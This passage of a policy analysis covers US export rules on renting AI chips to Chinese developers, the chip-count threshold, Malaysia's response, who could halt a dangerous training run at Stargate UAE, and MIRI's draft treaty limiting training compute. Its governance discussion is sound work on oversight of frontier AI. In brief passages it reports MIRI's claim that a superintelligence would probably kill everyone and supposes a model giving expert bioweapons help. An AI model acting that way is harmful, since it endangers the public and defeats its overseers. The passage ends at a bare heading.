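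In January 2009 the US Bureau of Industry and Security advised that selling computing power over a network was not an export, and it repeated this in 2014. The law firm Wiley Rein explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that American rules therefore did not stop a data centre from serving customers in countries that could not import the hardware. A Malaysian company could lawfully buy Nvidia chips and let engineers in Beijing use them remotely.

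In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused the Chinese developer Moonshot of acquiring servers with Nvidia's GB300 chips, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026). He said Moonshot had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. Buying the servers without a licence would have broken the 2023 rule. Using the chips in Thailand may not have broken it if a non-Chinese company owned them and rented them out.

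### A year of doubt

The Biden administration tried to require licenses for exporting advanced chips to almost every country. Its AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 as the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), also put the weights of some advanced unpublished models under export control. In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule.

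The Diffusion Rule had moved the 2023 requirement for the most powerful chips into a different part of the regulations, as part of its new worldwide licence. When the bureau stopped enforcing that licence, it unintentionally put the older requirement in doubt, and exporters asked whether they still needed permission to sell to a Chinese company's branch in, say, Malaysia.

A year later, on 31 May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) that the license requirement still applied and had applied throughout. The legal position remained unsettled because the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, had decided on 12 May that the non-enforcement announcement was a rule and could not formally take effect until Congress had received it. Rosenbaum and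 Levitt (2026), in *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, expect that decision to have little practical effect because the auditors cannot force the bureau to enforce anything.

In the guidance, the bureau did not ask anyone to switch off chips that had already arrived. "Bona fide" data centre operators who were otherwise following the rules could keep using, storing and servicing them until further notice. The bureau did not define "bona fide".

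| Period | Selling advanced chips to a Chinese company's branch in Malaysia | Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 to May 2025 | Licence needed | No licence |
| May 2025 to May 2026 | Licence needed, but some exporters were unsure | No licence |
| From 31 May 2026 | Licence needed, as the bureau confirmed | No licence |
| From 19 November 2026 | Licence needed | Licence needed for the chips if the service exceeds a threshold |

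### The rule of November 2026

The rule in the last row took effect on 19 November. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super intelligence" in that title means AI, because an executive order had told officials to change the term. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) reports that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations had never seen the bureau issue a rule it had not written itself.

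The stated purpose of *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is to make it harder for companies from China and the other listed countries to train advanced models on American chips. Its central provision still controls the movement of chips. Anyone who exports an advanced chip, re-exports it from one foreign country to another or transfers it within a country needs a licence if they know it will go into a data centre that gives "significant" computing power to Chinese companies. This applies to data centres in every country, and officials will judge each application case by case.

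"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. An operator cannot stay under the threshold simply by splitting a service between buildings, because the bureau adds up the computing in "linked" data centres, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Data centres are linked if their networks let them share resources, balance work and copy data as one system.

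The rule also covers chips whose use changes after they arrive. Suppose a Malaysian operator buys chips to serve local banks and a year later rents them to a Chinese developer. If the service exceeds the threshold, the operator needs an American licence, even if it bought the chips second-hand and had no part in the original export. The United States would be regulating a contract between a Malaysian company and a Chinese one for work done in Malaysia. Its legal claim would rest on the chip rather than on territory or nationality, because the chip remains subject to American export controls even inside a server made abroad. The bureau already applies its rules to advanced chips from foreign factories that use American technology, so it can claim authority over Nvidia chips made in Taiwan.

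Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt because the bureau does not think they pose the same threat. The same chips can train a recommendation system or a language model, so an inspector would need to know what the customer was running.

Separately, shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence, whoever the customer is, as shipments to the Emirates and some other countries already did. The bureau says these five countries carry a higher risk of chips being passed on to someone else. Companies with headquarters in the United States are exempt from this requirement if the shipments are reported to the bureau, which Stan says must be done monthly.

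That exemption could give the US government more power over training. If American cloud companies can get chips into Malaysia more easily than their competitors, they will probably run more of the country's AI compute. The government could then order an American operator to lock out a customer in Johor, instead of threatening to withhold a Malaysian operator's next delivery of chips.

The rule removes model weights from the control list, which changes little in practice because the government had already stopped enforcing that control. But it means the United States is tightening controls on the chips used to train models while dropping its specific control on the trained weights. The rule came five months after the government used export law to make Anthropic withdraw two models from all users.

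The rule also makes it harder for chip designers in China and the other countries that need licences to get advanced chips from foreign factories. A Chinese developer that loses its Nvidia chips in Malaysia will therefore find it harder to replace them with Chinese-designed chips. The bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster suggests that companies consider commenting on the threshold and on how the bureau adds up linked sites.

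### The threshold in chips

A chip's total processing performance is twice the theoretical maximum number of multiply-and-add steps it can do in a second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it is working with. The doubling reflects that each step counts as two operations. An Nvidia H100 can do about 495 trillion such steps a second on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. The threshold of 12,000,000 is therefore equal to about 760 H100s.

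In real training runs, chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If each chip averages 400 trillion operations a second, 760 of them together do about 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP a second. At that rate, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, the size at which the proposed FRONTIER Act would start to apply, would take a little over ten years.

A speed of 400 trillion operations per second is about 40% of the H100's theoretical maximum. At that speed, 200,000 chips would finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in just under five months, which is consistent with the estimate that such a run would need at least that many chips. Even at full theoretical speed and without faults, the 760 chips would need more than four years for 10²⁶ FLOP. Some developers do part of their training with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 handles twice as fast, and this could cut the theoretical minimum to about two years.

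Newer chips do not change the answer much, because the threshold is based on speed. A chip three times as fast has about three times the score, so an operator can rent out about a third as many before it needs a licence.

A developer can economically spend at most about nine months on one training run. In that time, 760 H100s, each running at 400 trillion operations a second, would do about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. That is below the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10²⁵ and about a seventieth of the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4. Meta's cluster for Llama 3 had about 22 times as many chips. A threshold of 760 H100s is therefore low enough to catch any frontier training run at a single site or a group of linked sites.

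A chip threshold would not cover everything a Chinese developer might want to do abroad. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a service just under the threshold could still answer questions for many users. Smaller training experiments would also stay below the threshold.

### What happens to chips already in use

Data centres that were already selling this much computing to Chinese companies when the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. If a Chinese developer began a training run in Johor in mid-November and it took as long as GPT-4's, a little over three months, the run could be nearly finished by the deadline without the operator having applied for a licence.

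Under the rule, an operator that misses the deadline and keeps its Chinese customers will "face future export restrictions". The bureau could refuse it new chips or put it on the Entity List, the trade blacklist that also affected Nexperia through its owner. But the chips already in the building would keep working, and nobody in Washington can turn them off because remote switches for AI chips are still only a proposal.

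This is a serious threat to an operator that wants to buy the next generation of chips, but much less serious to one that has a single Chinese customer and has already paid for its hardware. Early signs suggest that many operators want to keep buying. The Business Times reported in November that Asian data centres were sounding out American clients to replace Chinese demand. The rental price of Nvidia's B300 chip fell 7%, from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19 a few weeks later. This is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, though a change this small could have other causes.

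The bureau's one unused option against installed chips is to withdraw the permission it gave operators in May to keep servicing them. But a cluster with spare parts on site could probably keep running for weeks or months without outside help, so this would be a poor way to stop a dangerous training run in its last two weeks.

Morrison Foerster notes that the rule also contains "significant but contestable" assertions about the legality of earlier data centre deployments that served Chinese companies remotely. If those assertions are right, some operators may already have broken the law and could face penalties for those deployments as well as a loss of supply. The bureau's own advice from 2009 and 2014 would give them a strong defence.

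### Malaysia's position

The rule was bad news for Malaysia, which has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Shares in MN Holdings, a company in the sector, fell by as much as 19% on 17 November, the day after the rule became public, according to EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026).

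Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said the next day that operators should comply. He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and how the rule affected data centre services for third parties (The Star, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports*, 2026). His ministry planned to notify 117 approved data centre projects, but only after Washington had officially told it what was required (Malaysiakini, *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports*, 2026).

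A deputy minister then announced a review of chip shipments with the help of customs and other agencies, according to Alhadjri and Zain's *Malaysia to review AI chip shipments for illegal re-exports* (2026). The review is meant to find chips that leave Malaysia illegally. The central provision of the American rule concerns chips that stay in Malaysia while their users are in China, and customs officers at a port are unlikely to notice that kind of use.

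On 1 December Johari told parliament that the authorities could not properly enforce the American controls because they lacked records of who was buying the chips. The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that he had asked the United States for the importers' names. Malaysia could legally enter any of these buildings and cut the power, but it did not know which ones held the chips, and the United States, which knew more about the sales, could not enter them.

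Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said the same day that Malaysia accepted the rule for American companies but not limits on investors from elsewhere, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). This position is at odds with the rule, which exempts American companies from the new licence for shipments to Malaysia and requires it of everyone else. Anwar cannot make the bureau approve a shipment to a Malaysian or Chinese operator, but he can withhold Malaysia's help in finding out whom those operators serve.

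The rule provides for such a refusal by warning that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the American export system. The United States is using a permission it controls to change what happens in a place it does not govern, as it did when it withheld the cable licence at Miami in 1920. The threat is strong because Malaysia's data centres depend on continued supplies of American chips, and it gives the Malaysian government a reason to act against an operator that ignores the February deadline.

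The American side also has trouble finding out who uses the chips. Under the rule, exporters and data centres must check their customers' direct and indirect owners, but an exporter needs a licence only if it knows about the Chinese customer, and a long chain of companies can separate the two. US officials have long suspected Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of passing on Nvidia chips. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says some of the chips may have gone to China. Officials can lose track of chips even in sales of that size, and a rental contract will be harder still to trace because it moves no goods.

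### If the run in Johor were dangerous

If the US government found out that Alibaba's engineers were training a dangerous model in Johor, it could threaten to cut off the operator's supply of chips. That might work within days if the operator were frightened enough, or not at all. It could also ask Malaysia to cut the power. Malaysia could do that in an afternoon, but it would want evidence first, and it would be acting against an investor from China, its much larger neighbour. China showed in the Nexperia dispute how quickly it can respond to such a step with trade measures.

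The Chinese government has the surest control, since it could order the company's head office to stop the run and copy the checkpoints to China. The Malaysian government could prevent the copying only if it reached the storage first. But the Chinese government would give that order only if it was also worried about the model, and Chinese developers' progress against American competitors gives it a reason to let them continue.

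If the operator were American rather than Malaysian, the United States would also have a direct hold on the run.

### What Moonshot stands to lose

People familiar with Moonshot told The Business Times that the company expects the time between its major models to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all access to overseas computing. This is the most concrete estimate so far of how the November rule could affect a Chinese developer.

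If the interval depended only on computing power, a doubling would mean that about half of what Moonshot uses is abroad. It also depends on research, data and staff, so the true share could be larger or smaller. The estimate comes from unnamed people and assumes a complete loss of access. The rule does not impose that, because Moonshot could still rent below the threshold and an operator could apply for a licence to serve it. Moonshot may also be able to get more chips at home. In January 2026 the bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* ended the presumption that it would refuse exports of Nvidia's H200 to China and introduced individual review of applications.

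Moonshot AI has little computing power to spare. In July 2026, four months before the rule, it stopped taking new subscribers because demand had outrun its supply of chips soon after it released its Kimi K3 model, according to Shen (2026), in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*. A developer in this position has to choose between serving its customers and training its next model, and losing chips in Thailand or Malaysia would make that choice harder.

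Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, has delayed GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights), which it had planned to release in November. One of The Business Times' sources blamed the delay partly on American companies' defences against distillation (training on a stronger model's answers). The source expected the new limits on computing to push the launch into early 2027 or later. On 23 November Z.AI instead released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times as large.

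If Z.AI is right about its design, better engineering can make up for part of the lost computing, and the delay will be shorter than the loss of chips suggests. Kimi K3 is also evidence for this, since it came close to the leading American systems with far less computing (Yu 2026, *Chinese AI startup Moonshot dispute puts US-China AI cooperation at risk*). But K3 may owe some of its performance to distillation and to the GB300s in Thailand, and American companies and officials are now trying to close off both. Kratsios said that Moonshot had built K3 partly by distilling Anthropic's Fable model.

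## An American developer's cluster in Abu Dhabi

When a Malaysian operator rents chips to a Chinese developer, the US government can do little except threaten to withhold the next delivery. It would have much more power over Stargate UAE, a cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), because the developer, OpenAI, and the cloud company that will help operate it, Oracle, are both American. But an Emirati company is constructing the buildings and probably owns the chips, and the site is within range of Iranian drones.

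### Who builds, owns and runs it

OpenAI and its partners announced Stargate UAE in May 2025, a week after President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The cluster is to reach 1 gigawatt, about a fifth of the capacity of the planned UAE–US AI Campus, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi's G42 eyes chip options beyond Nvidia*.

G42, an Emirati AI company, is building the cluster. Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser and the president's brother, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report. G42 is paying for the buildings, and OpenAI and Oracle will operate the data centre, according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. How OpenAI and Oracle will divide the work is not public.

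It is less clear who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* names G42 as the likely owner and OpenAI as the user. But Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that in October 2025 the US government approved chip exports to the Emirates only for American companies such as Oracle, and that G42 had to insist publicly that it could own such chips safely. G42 received its own approval a month later, so Oracle may own some of the first chips.

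On 18 November 2026 Epoch AI still counted no working capacity at the site. In early December G42's data centre subsidiary, Khazna, finished the first two buildings, which are to supply 200 megawatts, and began commissioning them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*. Epoch AI expects this first phase to hold the equivalent of 253,000 H100 chips. It expects the site to reach its full gigawatt, with the equivalent of about 2 million H100s, around January 2028, at a cost of about $38 billion.

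The first phase alone would be big enough for a frontier training run. If each of its 253,000 H100-equivalents averaged 400 trillion operations a second, together they would do 10²⁷ FLOP in just under four months. That is twice the compute used to train xAI's Grok 4.

### What the two governments have agreed

According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025), the two governments reserved the campus's computing for large American cloud companies and other approved cloud providers. They promised to check customers' identities and prevent chips from being diverted. The Straits Times reports that, in return for the chips, the Emirates agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in Stargate's data centres in the United States.

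G42 then had to qualify for its chips in stages. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale to G42 of the equivalent of 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, on condition that the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025). Counting each GB300 as roughly 2.5 H100s, that is about a third of what the first phase needs. In February 2026 G42 built monitoring to American specifications into its data centres, according to The Next Web's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres*.

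A rule that took effect on 10 July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), went much further by listing companies that can receive advanced AI chips in the Emirates without a licence. OpenAI, Oracle and six other American companies are on the list indefinitely, while G42 and its subsidiary Core42 are on it only until 6 April 2027. After that they must apply again unless they "become U.S. companies". The rule does not define that phrase, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The Next Web, citing Bloomberg, reports that G42's executives have held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies.

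The list does not exempt anyone from the restrictions on particular users and uses, so G42 could not rely on it to supply a Chinese developer.

American law keeps individual export licences confidential, so outsiders cannot read the security conditions or learn what information the monitoring collects. The companies have not published their contracts either. The published terms cover who may receive the chips and who may rent them, but not who could order a run to stop or who would keep the files afterwards.

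### Training or serving users

The public announcements mostly describe a place for running finished models. Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub* quotes the partners' promise of "low latency inferencing", which means answering users quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* says the site could provide computing within a 2,000-mile radius, an area with up to half the world's population.

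The chips can also train models, and the published terms don't forbid it. Stargate UAE will probably serve users most of the time, but OpenAI could use the whole first phase for a training run if it had no better site.

Even a cluster that only serves users must store the finished weights, so running OpenAI's newest models in Abu Dhabi would put copies within reach of the Emirati government. Other host governments may already have copies within reach, because Brookings notes that data centres outside the United States play an important part in delivering AI services. If Washington ordered OpenAI to withdraw a model, as it ordered Anthropic to do in June 2026, OpenAI could cut off its users everywhere within hours, but the weights would stay in Abu Dhabi until somebody deleted them.

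### A dangerous run, party by party

Suppose that in the summer of 2027 OpenAI is six weeks into a training run that uses the cluster's entire first phase. G42 owns the chips, and tests show that the half-trained model gives expert help with biological weapons. Both governments want the run stopped. Nobody has tried to stop a run like this, so the table and the rest of this example are inferred from the published terms and earlier cases.

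| Party | First hour | First week | First months | Who could undo it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US government | Ask OpenAI and Oracle to stop | Issue an order under export law | Refuse G42 new chips; block payments to it | An American court |
| Emirati government | Tell G42 to cut the power | Send police to seize machines and storage | Keep the site closed | Nobody at the site; OpenAI could resume elsewhere |
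| OpenAI | Stop the run from California | Move or delete checkpoints | Resume elsewhere or abandon the model | Only someone with a checkpoint, the training software and a capable team |
| Oracle | Lock OpenAI out of the machines | Withdraw its staff | End its part in the project | G42 and OpenAI, by taking over its work |
| G42 | Cut the power | Keep the Americans' staff out | Offer the chips to another approved customer | The Emirati government |
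| Nvidia | Nothing | Stop technical support | Withhold parts and new chips | G42, for a while, with parts already in stock |

OpenAI could stop the run most cleanly. It would need no permission from anyone in Abu Dhabi, and its engineers know where the checkpoints are. It might also stop without an order, as it did in September 2026 when it paused the training of its most capable models.

If OpenAI resisted, the US government would have trouble forcing it to stop, because Congress has not passed either of the bills that would let officials halt a model. Export law fits this case slightly better than it fitted Anthropic's, because software that OpenAI sends to Abu Dhabi leaves the United States. The Commerce Department could therefore require a licence for each new version, which would stop engineers from sending the frequent repairs a large run needs. That would not stop the machines at once,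 though a frightened company would probably stop them itself.

The Emirati government hardly needs a legal power over G42, because its national security adviser controls the company. G42's technicians could cut power to the cluster, but they would have to switch off the batteries and generators as well as the grid supply. If Americans bought a majority of G42 before April 2027, the US government could also give orders to its board, but the buildings, technicians and police would still be in Abu Dhabi.

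Oracle's power to halt training depends on unpublished contracts. If its staff manage the machines' system software, they could lock OpenAI out in minutes, and G42 would need days or weeks to take over that work. If they manage only part of the cluster, OpenAI might keep training on the rest. Nvidia would take the longest to have any effect, because it has no publicly known way to turn off installed chips remotely.

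Cutting the power leaves the checkpoints on the disks. OpenAI would probably also have copies in the United States, which the Emirati police could not reach. A lasting halt would therefore need both governments to act, or OpenAI's honest cooperation. Whoever seized the disks would gain little if OpenAI had encrypted the files and kept the keys in the United States. During training, however, the weights are also in the chips' memory, where someone with access to the machines might be able to read them.

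### If Washington and Abu Dhabi disagree

If Abu Dhabi wanted the run stopped and Washington wanted it to continue, the Emirati government would prevail at first, because G42 would cut the power and no American could lawfully restore it. This, too, is inference. American troops are stationed at Al Dhafra Air Base, close to the site, but it is hard to imagine Washington sending them into an ally's data centre.

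OpenAI could resume the run in America from its latest saved copy, or checkpoint. A checkpoint takes up about 12 gigabytes for every billion weights, so one for a model with 3 trillion weights would be about 36 terabytes. Copying it abroad would take eight hours at 10 gigabits a second, or under an hour at 100. If OpenAI sent a copy home every day, it would lose a day or two of progress in a sudden shutdown. It would also need days or weeks to clear space on another cluster of that size and adapt its software.

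During those weeks Washington could take G42 off the list of approved companies and hold back chips for the rest of the campus. This would hurt the Emirates badly, but it would also hurt the American companies that planned to use the campus. The United States needs the Emirates as well. *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) links the looser export rules to the country's growing part in American strategy towards Iran. Washington would probably settle for getting the files back or seeing them destroyed, and leave the run in America. Abu Dhabi could keep the run from happening on its soil, but could do little more.

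If Washington wants the run stopped and Abu Dhabi wants it to continue, Washington is in the stronger position. OpenAI and Oracle would obey a binding order within hours, as Anthropic did. G42 would then have idle chips and perhaps a checkpoint. To continue the run, it would need a readable copy of the checkpoint, OpenAI's training software and people able to use both. It might be able to find the people, since Emirati researchers have trained their own models, such as the Falcon series. But they would be taking over the largest run in the country's history without the team that designed it.

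Over the following months, Washington could deny parts and new chips to the cluster, and G42's monitoring systems might show that somebody was still using the machines. The run would probably end. The checkpoint would be harder to deal with, because the Emirati government could forbid G42 to let anyone delete it, and Washington would be asking that government to prove it had kept no copy.

### The strikes of March 2026

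Iran had already attacked data centres in the region before OpenAI's was finished. In February 2026 American and Israeli airstrikes began a war with Iran, which fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In March Iran damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain. According to Brookings, Iranian state media claimed that Iran chose the Bahrain target because it supported American military and intelligence work.

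Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, groups of data centres with separate power supplies, so that a fire or power failure in one zone leaves the others working. But the damage in Bahrain spanned several zones and exceeded what the system could withstand, according to InfoQ's *AWS Cannot Restore Data Held Only in Damaged Middle East Availability Zones* (2026). Reuters counted only one damaged Amazon site in Bahrain, so either later strikes did more harm or the damage spread beyond the building that Iran hit.

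In mid-September, about six months after the strikes, Amazon said it could not restore data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three Emirati zones. Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, describes the Bahrain region as effectively offline. Customers had to move their work to other regions, according to *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

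After the German raid on Fanning Island in 1914, both cables were working again within 59 days. Amazon, one of the richest companies in the world, could not repair its Bahrain facilities in three times as long. A developer whose only checkpoints were there would have lost the model for good, while one with a copy in Ireland or Ohio would have lost the cluster and hours of work. Such an attack can permanently halt a developer that keeps no checkpoints elsewhere, but Iran could not have known in advance whether a developer had a copy.

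### Iran's threat, and the plan to spread out

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target. It included a map of the supposed location, with the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the cluster is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which Iran had already attacked.

Emirati officials have since been revising the plans for the campus. Sources told Reuters that the 10-square-mile site would probably become a network of data centres across the country, though the first phase would go ahead at the original site with some added protection. The officials were considering drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground buildings. They might put the most sensitive systems inside the mountains of Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and east. G42 told Reuters that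 work was progressing as planned. Reuters could not find out how close the officials were to a final design or what it would cost.

Spreading the cluster across distant sites would make it harder for Iran to stop a run with one attack, but the Emirati government could still order every site to close. Training would be more difficult because links between distant buildings are slower. American monitors would have more places to watch, some of them inside mountains.

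The Emirates' internet links to the rest of the world are another weakness. Much of the country's traffic with Europe goes through a few undersea cables in the Red Sea. When several of these broke in September 2025, connections in the Emirates slowed and Microsoft warned its cloud customers about delays.

Losing the cables would not halt training, since the chips exchange data inside the site and the engineers could supervise them over a slow satellite connection. It would interfere with the backups, because a 36-terabyte checkpoint would take more than three days to send at 1 gigabit a second. An attacker who broke the cables and struck the building a few days later would therefore destroy more of the run than one who only struck the building. Iran can reach both the cables and the building, whereas the cable cutters of the First World War mostly had to choose targets at sea or on undefended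 islands.

### For and against building abroad

Developers look abroad mainly because they are short of electricity. Connecting a large site to the grid can take years in parts of the United States. Some counties have suspended new data centres and some states are considering it, Brookings notes, although the United States is still one of the quickest places in the world to get power. Gulf governments offer energy, fast permits and a great deal of money. At full size, the campus could use power equal to a quarter of the Emirates' current demand, according to Zanon (2026) in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*.

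The strategic argument is that the Emirates will have large data centres in any case, and Washington would rather have OpenAI and Oracle run them than Chinese companies. Under the chip deal, G42 accepted American monitoring and may come under American ownership. This gives Washington much more power to halt a foreign run than it has in Johor.

Brookings, however, warns that a host state could use a cluster as leverage in a diplomatic dispute, and that moving out would be slow and expensive. The United States might also have to defend the site. Air defences and reinforced buildings help, but Brookings doubts that they can reliably protect against long attacks by cheap drones, and no agreement with the host can guarantee the site's physical safety. Spies and insiders could also steal the model weights.

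These objections apply more strongly to training than to serving users. A cluster in Abu Dhabi gives people in Mumbai or Nairobi faster answers, but a training run doesn't benefit from being near users. A developer that loses a site serving users can send their questions to other sites, but if it loses its largest training cluster, it has to find another in a crowded market. Unless American sites run out of power, there is little reason to put the biggest runs in the Gulf.

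People who worry that Washington would be too slow to stop an American company might see the host's leverage as an advantage, because an Emirati veto would be one more way to interrupt a dangerous run. But as the example shows, the veto would be weak, because OpenAI could move the run back to the United States. It would also mean that another government had access to the weights.

### Digital embassies

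One proposed answer to the conflict between host and owner is a digital embassy, a data centre that stands in one country but operates under another's law. Estonia set up the first in 2017, when it agreed with Luxembourg to keep copies of its most important state records there. Luxembourg's officials need Estonia's permission to enter its part of the data centre, as they would for an embassy. In February 2025 France and the Emirates announced plans for "virtual data embassies" in both countries.

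Estonia wanted a safe place for its government's records. A draft law that Saudi Arabia published in April 2025 would go further. It would let some data centres in the kingdom, including ones that serve private customers, operate under the law of a foreign government that had signed an agreement with Saudi Arabia. A similar agreement between the United States and the United Arab Emirates could put OpenAI's machines in Abu Dhabi under American law.

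That would settle some of the legal arguments in the example. An American order to stop a run would no longer compete with Emirati law, and the Emirati police would have no right to seize the disks. If the Emirates kept its word, Washington could be more confident that the checkpoints would return to the United States.

An agreement treating the cluster like an embassy would do much less to keep a run going than to protect its data. An embassy depends on its host for electricity and communications, and the Emirati government could cut both without entering the site. During the Second World War, the German embassy in Stockholm was legally protected, but Sweden tapped its telegraph lines where they crossed Swedish soil. An Emirati government determined to copy the weights could also break the agreement and take the disks. Doing so would damage its chip supply and its reputation as a safe place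 for other countries' data, which is a strong reason to comply, but Washington would have no way to stop the seizure as it happened.

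## A proposed agreement to halt training wherever the chips stand

In Abu Dhabi and Johor, a government that wants to stop a training run may need help from another government that wants it to continue. Governments could avoid this by agreeing beforehand which runs they will all stop. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted such a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation which argues that an AI far more capable than humans would probably kill everyone if developers built it with present methods. Their treaty would prevent such a superintelligence until researchers know how to make one safely, which could take decades. They acknowledge that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

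### Who would join, and what they would ban

The United States and China would lead the proposed treaty, because most frontier development happens there. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries paused, the next developer would probably need a couple of years to catch up. The treaty therefore has to cover nearly every country.

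The American and Chinese governments would form an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A technical body under the council would keep the records, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits. Taiwan, where TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, could not easily sign a treaty alongside China. But it already accepts international inspection of its nuclear sites without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the draft suggests a similar arrangement for chips.

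Members would ban every training run above 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in the proposed FRONTIER Act. xAI's Grok 4 used about 500 times the agreement's limit. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need permission. The developer would have to show inspectors its code and data, and an American and a Chinese inspector at the site would each have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could then ask for checkpoints and order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities.

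Many models above the limit already exist, and developers have published the weights of some of them. The treaty could not withdraw the published weights, so it would cap any further training of an existing model at 10²³ FLOP.

Under the draft agreement, both Malaysia and China would have to prevent a Chinese company from carrying out a banned training run in Malaysia, Malaysia because the run would be on its soil and China because the company is Chinese. The draft also restricts research into better training methods. The commentary on that rule gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. Each of the three governments would have to stop the part that happened under its authority.

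### Sixteen chips

Members would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The November 2026 US rule on renting chips to Chinese companies applies from about 760 chips. Scher and colleagues chose 16 because few individuals own that many and because a cluster that small is slow, needing about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴.

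Owners would keep their chips. Large data centres could stay where they are, under monitoring, while owners of small clusters would move their chips into monitored buildings and use them remotely. Each government would have 120 days to submit a register of the chips' locations, types and quantities. After that, anyone who wanted to move chips would have to give 14 days' notice and get approval.

The deadline looks too short even by the draft's own timetable. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth and the rest within two years. Satellites can detect a big site by its power lines and heat, but officials would have to trace a small one through sales records, interviews and informers. A cluster of almost 100 chips needs about four months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so its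 owner could finish a banned run before anybody found it. The resulting model would be far behind the frontier and probably not very dangerous.

### How inspectors would check

Large clusters, by contrast, could break the limit within hours. If the 253,000 H100-equivalents planned for the first phase of Stargate UAE each averaged 400 trillion operations a second, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Inspectors who arrived the next day would be too late to prevent the violation, though a training run the size of Grok 4's would still have about eight weeks left. The treaty therefore calls for continuous monitoring at every registered site.

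Inspectors would mainly need to distinguish training from ordinary use. Training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so an inspector could have the fast cables replaced with slow ones, leaving the cluster able to answer users but not to train a large model. Inspectors could also monitor the site's power use, ask the operator to declare its computations, and repeat some of them to check the results. If inspectors could not find out what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

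If a government suspected a secret site, it could ask for a "challenge inspection". The host state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's approval.

It is much harder to check whether people are using a finished model for something dangerous. Scher and colleagues thought that using the models of August 2025 would not, by itself, speed up the development of superintelligence much, but they warned that the problem would get harder as models became more capable. The training limits would not take a model like Mythos 5 out of use, though its existing capabilities worried American officials in June 2026.

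### If a state refused

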